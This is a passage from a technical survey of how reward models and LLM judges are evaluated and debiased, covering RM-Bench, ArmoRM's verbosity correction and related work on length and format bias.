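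Even a perfect judge would not match these ratings exactly, because people don't match one another. Suppose a rating is the sum of a true value and random noise, and call the share of the variation that comes from the true values the reliability. Then a judge that knew every true value would reach this correlation with the ratings:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

If the reliability is 0.5, half the variation is noise and the limit is 0.71. Averaging several raters cancels some of the noise and raises the limit. The kappa values for the final HelpSteer2 dataset can serve as rough estimates of the reliability of one person's ratings, which gives these limits:

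| Attribute | Compared with one rater | Compared with the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Verbosity | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Complexity | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The real limits are lower because the dataset's creators discarded ratings that disagreed. The table still shows why a judge could seem worse at rating coherence than helpfulness when it isn't.

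However, noise doesn't explain the modest results in *AutoMetrics*. Kendall's tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation. For data that follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.34 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51, and the 0.43 for verbosity to about 0.63. These conversions are approximate because ratings from 0 to 4 don't follow a bell curve, but both correlations are well below the limits set by noise, so the judges had room to improve.

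Noise in the human ratings lowers every judge's agreement with them. Annotators tend to prefer long answers, and a judge that also scores long answers higher will agree with them more, so high agreement can't rule out a length bias.

### Judges built for one task

Researchers in translation and summarisation were training automatic metrics to predict human ratings long before reward models existed. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that metric and reward model researchers do the same work but largely ignore each other. Fewer than 10% of the citations in either field are to papers in the other. Two small experiments tested whether this separation matters.

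One comparison used pairs of translations that people had rated almost equally well, and measured how often each judge picked the one with the higher human rating. CometKiwi, a specialised translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, beat GPT-4o, a far larger general model, on translations from English but lost to it on translations into English. From English, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time for Chinese and 68% for German, compared with 80% and 61% for GPT-4o. Into English, it was right 59% of the time for both languages, compared with GPT-4o's 77% for Chinese and 71% for German.

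The other experiment tested how well automatic judges rate whether a summary's claims are supported by the original article. A metric trained for this task reached a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, while prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached at most 0.50. The metric was trained on human ratings from the same dataset, so part of its lead may come from fitting how those particular annotators applied the instructions.

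The reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, whereas two people agreed only 73% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the models rely on similar features. If so, a panel of several language models protects against errors less than it appears to, because voting can't correct a mistake they share.

None of the competing methods in these experiments was a trained reward model. The results suggest that a judge trained on one well-defined quality can beat a general one, which gives some support to scoring attributes separately. But each HelpSteer attribute has to be scored on every kind of prompt, from recipes to contracts, a much broader task than checking a summary against an article.

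### Ranking whole systems

People often use judges to compare systems rather than single answers. Averaging a judge's scores over many prompts reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias.

Suppose system A writes the better answer to 60% of prompts and system B to 40%, and a judge is right about 70% of the pairs. If its errors are random, A wins 54% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Over 1,000 prompts, A is almost certain to rank first.

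Now suppose that A's answers are always shorter and that the judge favours longer ones, so it is right 91% of the time when the longer answer is better but only 56% of the time when the shorter one is. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but A wins only 37% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.09). The judge therefore ranks the worse system first, and adding more prompts will only make the wrong result look more certain. RewardBench would give both judges the same score if the shorter answer were also better in 60% of its pairs.

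Preference Proxy Evaluations is a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues released in 2024. As Malik and colleagues describe it, one part tests whether judges can find correct answers to questions from existing tests, and the other measures how often a judge agrees with human choices between two answers to questions written by people. The benchmark is meant to predict how well reward models perform when used to train policies, which Frick and colleagues also examined.

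Malik and colleagues ran a similar check on RewardBench 2. One language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the answers they selected, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-n selection.

Benchmark scores were a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Policy quality depended more on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same original model. When they did not, even reward models near the top of the benchmark often failed to improve the policy. The researchers advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead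 of using the model itself.

Huo and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about MRMBench. They trained ten reward models, used each to train a policy, and compared the policies' win rates with the reward models' benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench (a test in which style can mislead the judge), and 0.34 for RewardBench. But the ten reward models differed only in their base model (one of two) and the amount of preference data used to train them, so this shows mainly that MRMBench detects the benefit of more data. GPT-4 determined most of the win rates, and human judges checked a smaller sample.

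All of these experiments test which judge works best for training or selection. None of them compares a reward model's ranking of existing systems with a human ranking, so they don't show how much length bias distorts such rankings.

### Better benchmark scores and social bias

Accuracy scores can also miss biases other than length. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models, including ArmoRM, on pairs of sentences that differed in whether they fitted a stereotype. They compared the results with RewardBench scores for the 24 models that had them.

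Models with higher benchmark scores more often preferred the sentence that went against a stereotype about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) or religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, so higher-scoring models may have favoured gender stereotypes slightly more, though with 24 models a value of that size could be chance. They showed no sign of the improvement seen for race and religion. An average over all the stereotypes can look neutral because opposite tendencies cancel out.

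The same paper also shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the wording of the test. INF-ORM-70B had the highest RewardBench score of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely. When it had to pick the more pleasant of two situations, it was right 42% of the time if the situations appeared as replies to a generic question, and 69% of the time if the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. On one set of everyday moral judgments, clearer instructions raised its accuracy from 39% to nearly 100%. The model evidently needed a prompt that specified what an answer should achieve to judge the answer accurately.

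## RM-Bench: correct short answers against wrong long ones

Benchmarks for reward models often pair a strong language model's answer with a weaker model's. A judge can then do well by recognising the style of the strong model, whose answers tend to be longer and better formatted. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed this shortcut in *RM-Bench* by having the same model write both the correct and the wrong answer, and by testing every pair in several styles. The benchmark measures how often a judge still prefers the correct answer when the wrong one is longer and better formatted. They also used it to check whether Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's correctness and verbosity scores measure different things.

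### How the team built the pairs

RM-Bench covers four domains. The last three columns give the average length of the correct answers in tokens.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answer | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 | It contains a factual error | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Maths | 529 | Its result is wrong | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 228 | It fails the tests | 503 | 628 | 664 |
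| Safety | 441 | It refuses a harmless request or helps with a harmful one | 25 | 172 | 385 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, and the team introduced the errors by prompting or sampling. For the 284 harmful requests, the correct answer is a refusal, and a different model wrote the wrong one. People checked the chat answers, and programs checked the maths and code. The paper gives both 183 and 129 as the number of chat prompts, but only 183 fits its published accuracies.

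GPT-4o's original answers were long and used Markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points. The team had GPT-4o remove the formatting for a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that for a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct answers and three wrong ones.

### Nine comparisons for each prompt

Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons, which the team sorted into three levels of difficulty:

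| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

For each cell, RM-Bench measures how often the judge scores the correct answer higher. Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of the three cells with that label. Random guessing would score 50% on each. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones.

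The paper illustrates the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, scored by a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The first answer correctly says in 24 words that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, but it scored only 0.01 lower, at 4.47. The third adds seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer, and it scored 4.66, which is 0.19 higher than the second.

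This judge already penalized wordiness. Its model card, *URM-LLaMa-3-8B* by LxzGordon, says it combines its five attribute scores using Nemotron's weights. Unless the added words did not raise its verbosity score, gains in its other scores must have outweighed the penalty.

### Nemotron against Skywork

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which returns a single score, had the highest overall result in the paper at 70.1%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which returns five attribute scores, reached 69.5%. Two pairs of related models in the table help to interpret this comparison.

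| Judge | Scores | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Five | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | One | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| URM, built on that Skywork model | Five | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | One | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| URM, built on FsfairX | Five | 80.2 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 28.7 |

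Style affected Nemotron's verdicts much less than Skywork's, but Nemotron was no better at spotting errors. It was 3.3 points less accurate than Skywork when both answers had the same style, and its losses on easy pairs offset its gains on hard ones.

The comparison also doesn't show that having five scores made the difference, because Nemotron is over 40 times larger than the Skywork model and its developers used different training data. A later Nvidia model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward, allows a comparison with more similar training data. It gives a single score, and Nvidia trained it only on HelpSteer2 data, which contains the same answers Nemotron learned from. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists its accuracy as 92.2% on easy pairs, 76.5% on normal ones and 47.8% on hard ones. The gap between easy and hard pairs is 44.4 points, even larger than the Skywork model's.

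The two URM models show that size isn't the whole explanation. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained the Skywork and FsfairX models further to predict HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. In both cases hard accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points, easy accuracy fell by 5 to 6, and normal accuracy fell by about 1.5. According to LxzGordon, the URM built on Skywork learns its own weights from preference pairs, so the pattern doesn't depend on Nvidia's fixed weights. Training on attributes seems to make a judge less sensitive to style, at least in these two cases. It's unclear how much of this comes from the ratings and how much from the way the scores are combined.

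Nemotron's hard accuracy of 56.1% also owes a lot to one domain:

| Hard accuracy | Nemotron | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 52.1 | 33.9 |
| Maths | 43.0 | 28.4 |
| Code | 48.5 | 30.7 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 65.8 | 89.6 |
| Safety, harmful requests | 95.9 | 97.2 |

Outside the safety prompts, when the wrong answer was more elaborate, Nemotron preferred the correct answer about half the time and Skywork about a third of the time. Skywork was far better on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

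A small gap between easy and hard accuracy can come from good or poor judgment, since random guessing would produce no gap. Hard accuracy alone can also mislead, because the correct answer in a hard pair is always the plainer one. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model used as a judge, reached 69.4% on hard pairs, one of the two highest results in the paper, but only 57.5% on easy pairs, so part of its success on hard pairs came from preferring plain answers.

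Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, produced this trade-off deliberately. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's loss on easy, normal and hard pairs, then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy went from 66.9% to 66.4%. Using a second, finer set of targets raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

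### Do the correctness and verbosity scores separate?

Liu and colleagues plotted Nemotron's correctness score against its verbosity score for the concise answers and the detailed plain-text ones. If the two scores measured separate things, the answers would form four groups. Correct answers would have high correctness scores whatever their length, and detailed answers would have high verbosity scores whether right or wrong.

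Nemotron's scores clearly separated correct answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain. In maths and code, the scores overlapped heavily. The team concluded that Nemotron has trouble separating correctness from other factors when the differences are subtle. Safety is easier because telling a refusal from a set of harmful instructions takes no calculation or knowledge of facts.

The overlap is good evidence that the correctness score often misses errors in maths and code, but weaker evidence that length distorts the score. A judge that can't find the mistake in a proof would give the correct and incorrect versions similar correctness scores even if it ignored length. Comparing concise and detailed versions of the same answer would reveal a length effect, but the paper gives no correctness scores for them.

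The plot also mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose the correct and wrong answers score 3.8 and 3.6 on one question, and 2.9 and 2.7 on a harder one. The judge ranks the correct answer higher both times, but the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap when pooled. Nemotron's normal accuracy was about 60% in both maths and code, so it ranked correct answers above wrong ones slightly more often than chance, though a plot of pooled scores might not show this.

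The smaller attribute-scoring models that Zhang and colleagues tested on RM-Bench did worse. Trained on HelpSteer2's ratings alone, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 51.8% overall and the 7-billion-parameter model 52.0%. Adding preference pairs raised these scores to 54.1% and 64.4%. The models take a plain average of their attribute scores, which rewards verbosity and may have lowered their accuracy on hard pairs. Even so, learning to predict correctness ratings was not enough for these models to recognise correct answers.

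### Limits of the test

RM-Bench doesn't fully separate length from formatting. It has no concise answers with Markdown, and its Markdown answers are longer than its detailed plain-text ones. In the safety domain, removing the formatting cut correct answers from 385 tokens to 172, so it must have removed text as well as symbols. Only one of the three hard comparisons, concise against detailed plain text, uses no Markdown, and the published hard accuracies average it with the other two.

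The length difference also varies widely. In that comparison, the wrong answer is about ten times as long as the correct one in chat (406 tokens against 40), but only about 24% longer in code (623 against 503). A judge's hard accuracy in code is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle large differences in length.

Summarising can also remove a step or explanation that a user would want, or part of the error in a wrong answer. The loss is probably smallest for short factual questions and largest for maths and code, where the explanation is often part of the answer. The paper describes checks on the original answers but not on the rewritten ones.

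It is also unclear how the team scored multi-attribute models. The paper says that the team compared scores "element-wise", but this doesn't always produce a winner, because one answer can have the higher correctness score and the other the higher verbosity score. The example code in the team's online repository, THU-KEG's *RM-Bench*, compares a single number per answer, but a separate script handles Nvidia's models.

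The team most likely used Nvidia's weights. The paper's wording may come from Nvidia's model card for *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM*, which describes its own weighted sum as "elementwise multiplication". If the team did use Nvidia's weights, Nemotron's results include a fixed deduction for verbosity, and some of its smaller gap may come from that deduction instead of a better correctness score. Repeating the nine comparisons with the correctness score alone would settle the question.

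The result for Nvidia's 70B model is another reason to check the scoring. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the model at 88.8% on RewardBench but only 52.5% on RM-Bench. In the safety domains, it scored 92.8% and 51.2%. Both URM models, which learned from the same ratings, scored above 90% on RM-Bench's safety questions. Those questions should be easy for a model this good on RewardBench, so its scores may well have been combined or read incorrectly.

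Limited evidence suggests that RM-Bench predicts how well a reward model trains a policy. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them. Across tests of maths, code and safety, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, 0.55 could be due to chance (p = 0.07), though Liu and colleagues call the correlation strong in their abstract. Among the same four models, higher hard accuracy in chat was associated with policies that relied less on length and Markdown to win comparisons.

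### Reward models since 2024

The 2024 scores no longer represent what reward models can do. These are results for newer judges, where a dash means that the source gives no figure:

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
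| The same, with more training pairs (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted to judge (2025) | – | – | 80.2 | 85.3 |
| RightDiff, Qwen3 8B (2026) | – | – | – | 76.1 |

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models return a single score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs, which people and language models had selected and checked. The best model nearly closed the gap between easy and hard pairs without predicting any attributes. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the prompts, since RM-Bench takes them from public benchmarks and the training pairs came from more than 40 public sources.

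The Qwen3 versions were trained on the same data, so comparing them shows the effect of using a more capable model. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, easy accuracy barely changed, but hard accuracy rose by 15 points and normal accuracy by 8. The larger model was better at recognising correct answers, so style had less influence on the result.

Results for DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering, support the same explanation. In maths, where it can work out the solution itself, its accuracy was 93.6% overall and 93.0% on hard pairs, so style made almost no difference. In chat, where it has to recall facts, its accuracy was 84.2% overall but only 72.6% on hard pairs.

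But reasoning about the answers doesn't guarantee a high score. Chen and colleagues trained RightDiff to list the differences between two answers, ignore those in length and formatting unless the prompt asked for them, and judge the rest. It beat the other small judges in their comparison, which didn't include Skywork-Reward-V2, but scored only 63.2% on code. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a general language model a packaged set of evaluation instructions, scored 91.5% with a 27-billion-parameter model and 84.2% with a larger one.

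Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. For InternLM2-20B, an older reward model, Liu and colleagues reported a hard accuracy of 50.7%, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported 62.8%. This 12.1-point gap is larger than the one between Nemotron and Skywork in the original paper, but much smaller than the improvement since then.

The best new judges also do well on easy pairs, so they have not simply learned to prefer short answers. But the detailed answers in RM-Bench are supposed to contain useful information, so RM-Bench, unlike the matched pairs of Fein and colleagues, doesn't test how a judge scores padding.

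## ArmoRM: subtracting verbosity from nineteen scores

In Nvidia's model cards, verbosity has the same negative weight for every prompt. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model released in May 2024, instead calculates its verbosity penalty from data and weights its scores differently for each prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) set out to build a judge whose decisions people could inspect and adjust. For example, if 40% of an answer's score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, a developer could see the bias and remove length's contribution.

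### Nineteen ratings from a frozen model

The team started from FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model with a single score, and replaced its scoring layer with a linear layer that has nineteen outputs. The rest of the model stayed frozen, meaning that training did not change it. The hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the new layer has only about 78,000 weights, and the team fitted them by linear regression on an ordinary processor. The ratings came from eight datasets:

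| Dataset | Rated answers | What the ratings cover |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability of code |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One overall score |
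| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Whether the answer is safe |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | A language model's verdict |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Instruction-following, shared with UltraFeedback |

Wang and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1 and kept similar ratings from different raters separate. For example, people rated helpfulness for HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated it for UltraFeedback, following different instructions.

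No answer has all nineteen ratings, so the loss uses only the ratings each answer has. Because the rest of the model is frozen, this amounts to nineteen separate regressions on the same hidden states. Learning to predict verbosity therefore can't make ArmoRM's correctness score less sensitive to wordiness, and ArmoRM has to remove verbosity from its scores afterwards. In Nvidia's models, learning to predict verbosity might reduce that sensitivity, because training also changes the hidden state that all the scores share.

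### Weights that depend on the prompt

A second, small neural network, called the gating layer, sets how much each score counts. It takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, and outputs nineteen nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful answer, but little for a maths problem. In the invented example below, which uses three of the scores, someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the judge compares instructions with a refusal.

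| | Safety | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for a dangerous request | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Weights for a maths problem | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Scores of the instructions | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Scores of the refusal | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The refusal scores higher than the instructions, 0.76 to 0.31, with the weights for a dangerous request, but it would score lower, 0.45 to 0.77, with the weights for a maths problem.

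The gating layer computes the weights from the prompt alone, so all answers to one prompt get the same weights. The weights can differ between prompts, so the combined scores of answers to different prompts are not on a common scale, even though the nineteen ratings are.

The team trained the gating layer on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss multiplies the gap between two scores by an adjustable factor, which starts at 100, to compensate for the scores' narrow range. At that starting value, the factor raises the predicted chance of winning for a gap of 0.05 from 51% to 99%.

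In the version of the paper published at EMNLP, Wang and colleagues compared the gating layer with a single set of weights learned in the same way. The gating layer raised accuracy on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category from 62.3% to 76.8% and on reasoning from 92.5% to 97.3%. Accuracy in the other categories changed by less than three points. Both versions included the verbosity correction, so the comparison doesn't show what the correction contributed.

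The weights can be hard to interpret. RLHFlow's model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists the three largest in magnitude, after the verbosity correction, for a request for synonyms of "beautiful": 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction-following. The largest weight is therefore on a score that ArmoRM learned from programming answers, although the request is about vocabulary.

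Training favours weights that predict the preference labels, whether or not they make sense to a person. A score's name is also a poor guide to what it measures on prompts unlike those in its training data. A developer would learn little from these weights about why one list of synonyms scored higher than another.

### The correction

Wang and colleagues report that most of the nineteen scores are highly correlated with verbosity, which they take as a sign of strong bias. The gating layer can't remove this bias, because its weights are never negative. If every score tends to rise with verbosity, a weighted average of them does too.

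The team therefore corrects each score before the gating layer's weights apply:

r′ = r − λ × r_verbosity

Here r is one of the scores, r_verbosity is ArmoRM's prediction of HelpSteer's verbosity rating, and r′ is the corrected score. Each score has its own λ, chosen so that r′ has zero correlation with r_verbosity on the reference dataset UltraFeedback, which contains answers by several language models to about 64,000 prompts.

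With Pearson correlation, the ordinary kind, λ has a simple formula:

λ = correlation × (standard deviation of the score / standard deviation of verbosity)

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity, and the standard deviations are 1 for the score and 0.8 for verbosity. Then λ is 0.6 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.75. On average, each extra point of verbosity comes with 0.75 extra points of score, and the correction subtracts exactly that amount. Here is its effect on three invented answers to the same prompt:

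| Answer | Score | Verbosity | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75 |
| Detailed | 3.6 | 2 | 3.6 − 1.50 = 2.10 |
| Padded | 3.8 | 3 | 3.8 − 2.25 = 1.55 |

The padded answer drops from first place to last. The detailed answer still beats the brief one, because it originally scored 1.1 points higher and the correction subtracts only 0.75 for its extra point of verbosity.

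The paper instead used Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. This reduces the influence of extreme scores on λ, but the formula above no longer applies, and finding λ requires trying values until the rank correlation reaches zero.

The separate deductions add up to one negative weight on verbosity in the combined score, which is −0.109 in the model card's example. Unlike Nvidia's penalty, this weight changes with the prompt, because the gating layer may weight scores with a large λ more heavily on one prompt and scores with a small λ more heavily on another.

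### What zero correlation leaves in place

The correction removes correlation with predicted verbosity, not with the number of tokens. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.6 with both predicted verbosity and length, and those two have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. After a Pearson correction, the score's correlation with length is

(0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.18 / 0.8 = 0.225

Some of the preference for length remains after the correction. If the score's original correlation with length had been only 0.3, the same correction would have lowered it to −0.15, and longer answers would tend to score lower.

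ArmoRM can also mispredict verbosity. For the list of synonyms, RLHFlow reports a human verbosity rating of 2 and a predicted rating of 1.3. One example can't show how common such errors are, but when ArmoRM underestimates an answer's verbosity, it deducts too little.

Another weakness is that λ depends on the reference data. If each point of verbosity adds only 0.4 points of score on a new set of prompts, a λ of 0.75 subtracts 0.35 too much for each point. If it adds a full point, wordy answers keep an advantage of 0.25 for each point. The link between length and preference varies between datasets. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared four datasets. In the two that GPT-4 had labelled, preferred answers were longer than the others by 13% (a version of UltraFeedback) and 36% (comparisons from the AlpacaEval benchmark).

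Even on UltraFeedback, the combined score can correlate with verbosity when none of the individual scores does. Suppose one corrected score still rises with verbosity on requests for explanations but falls with it on yes-or-no questions. These effects can cancel out over the whole dataset. If the gating layer gives this score a large weight only on requests for explanations, the combined score will still rise with verbosity on those requests.

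Training may even lead the gating layer to restore some preference for length. The layer learns to predict which answer was preferred, and weights that favor length could lower its loss because the preferred answer is often the longer one. In a collection of 700,000 preference pairs that includes several of the gating layer's datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 167 words and rejected answers averaged 140.

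The correction can also remove too much. It treats the whole correlation with verbosity as bias, but a high verbosity rating can reflect useful detail as well as padding, and longer answers may score higher because they are more complete. In the worked example, the subtraction removes 36% of the variance in the score (0.6²), and the calculation doesn't show how much of that was bias.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a different correction, questions whether human preferences are independent of length. It notes that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and sometimes ask for long answers. If preferences do depend on length, a judge whose scores are uncorrelated with length would undervalue some good long answers.

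### Measurements of the remaining bias

Little published evidence shows how much length bias ArmoRM still has. The most direct test is in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining the inner workings of reward models. The test compares pairs of answers with the same content, one three to four times as long as the other, and reports the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

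For ArmoRM this was −0.02, or almost no measured bias. A single-score Skywork model got −1.13, meaning that it marked the longer answers down. The test used only three pairs, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, and neither result rules out a large bias in either direction. Nadaf describes these built-in tests as diagnostic and recommends at least 30 pairs for reliable conclusions.

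In a larger test of formatting, Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs of answers for each of six features, with the two answers in a pair identical except for that feature. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer with the feature, counting ties as half. A model unaffected by the feature would score 50%.

| Feature | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 50.5% |
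| Emojis | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Links | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 28.5% |

ArmoRM and FsfairX compute the same hidden states, so the differences between them come from the layers ArmoRM adds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scoring several attributes reduces format bias. That holds for lists and emojis, but ArmoRM is further than FsfairX from the neutral 50% on links and affirmative tone. Across the six features, the average distance from 50% falls only from 24 points for FsfairX to 19 for ArmoRM.

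ArmoRM's preference for bold text is as strong as FsfairX's. Bolding adds no words, so there is little reason to expect a verbosity correction to affect that preference. The table can't show which part of ArmoRM caused each change, because ArmoRM differs from FsfairX in its scores, its gating layer and the subtraction.

### How the scoring directions relate

The weights for each of ArmoRM's nineteen scores form a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises fastest when the hidden state moves in that direction. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The reward-lens library can extract all nineteen directions, but Nadaf reports cosines for a different set of directions.

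The library computes four directions in the hidden state, one each for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For each direction, it takes pairs of answers that differ in that quality, subtracts the hidden state of the worse answer from that of the better one, and averages the results. The cosines between the four directions range from 0.341 to 0.954 for ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 for the Skywork model. All are positive, so a change in the hidden state that goes with an improvement in one quality tends to go with an improvement in the others.

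This overlap is a property of the hidden states that ArmoRM took over from FsfairX. Neither the overlap nor the cosines between the nineteen directions can show how closely the nineteen scores follow one another. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, and one score depends only on the first while another depends only on the second, the scores are perfectly correlated even though their directions are at right angles. Correlating the scores themselves on real answers is a better way to find out how far correctness rises with verbosity.

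Nadaf also measured how the score changes when the hidden state moves in the direction of greater verbosity. The Skywork model's score rose, even though that model had scored the longer answers lower in the length test. ArmoRM's score fell very slightly.

Nadaf's result for ArmoRM seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' report that most of the model's scores rise with verbosity. But Nadaf's analysis uses the plain average of the nineteen directions, without the gating layer or the subtraction, so it tests neither the correction nor the score that ArmoRM's users receive. Its direction for verbosity also comes from a small set of default examples.

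Nadaf also found that the parts of the network that contribute most to the score differ more between qualities in ArmoRM than in the Skywork model. Nadaf links this difference to ArmoRM's multi-attribute design. That explanation is doubtful, because the layers in question come unchanged from FsfairX, a model trained to give one score. Nadaf also reports that a part's contribution to the score hardly predicts how much the score changes when that part is altered.

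### ArmoRM as a judge

In a blog post announcing ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) suggested that the model could replace GPT-4 in many annotation jobs and serve as the judge for benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Using it as a benchmark judge is riskier, because any remaining length bias could distort the ranking.

Other researchers have used ArmoRM to prepare training data. *PIKA* (2025), which builds synthetic datasets, compared it with the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 in the same pipeline. The resulting policies won 30.1% and 30.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, respectively, or 29.9% and 31.0% after adjusting for length. The adjustment changed both results by less than a percentage point, so neither policy seems to have gained much from writing longer answers.

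In an analysis of 5,000 prompts from the same project, the answers averaged about 5,000 characters, ten times the average in HelpSteer. For answers that long, ArmoRM has to predict verbosity far outside the range of the ratings it learned from, so the size of its deduction is less certain.

*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses ArmoRM to help remove personal information from a message before it reaches a cloud service. A language model deletes each private detail or replaces it with something vaguer, and ArmoRM scores the new sentence. The search continues until a rewrite scores above a threshold or the system reaches its computing limit.

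Length bias could matter even though these texts are short. Deleting a detail shortens a sentence more than replacing it with a vaguer phrase, so a judge that penalises extra words could favour deletion even when the vaguer phrase would keep more of the meaning. A judge that rewards extra words could instead favour replacement. The threshold is also a problem because ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, so the same score may not indicate the same quality for two different messages.

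## ODIN and later methods that remove length from the reward

ArmoRM subtracts predicted verbosity from the scores of a frozen model. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove length while training the reward model. They gave the model two outputs, trained one to track the number of tokens in the answer, and then discarded that output. Later methods change the training data, add other penalties to the loss, or correct a finished model without retraining it.

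### Two outputs on one hidden state

ODIN's outputs are two linear layers that read the same hidden state. Q is the score meant to capture quality, and L is the score meant to capture length. The model learns from ordinary preference pairs, and its preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

S = Q + L

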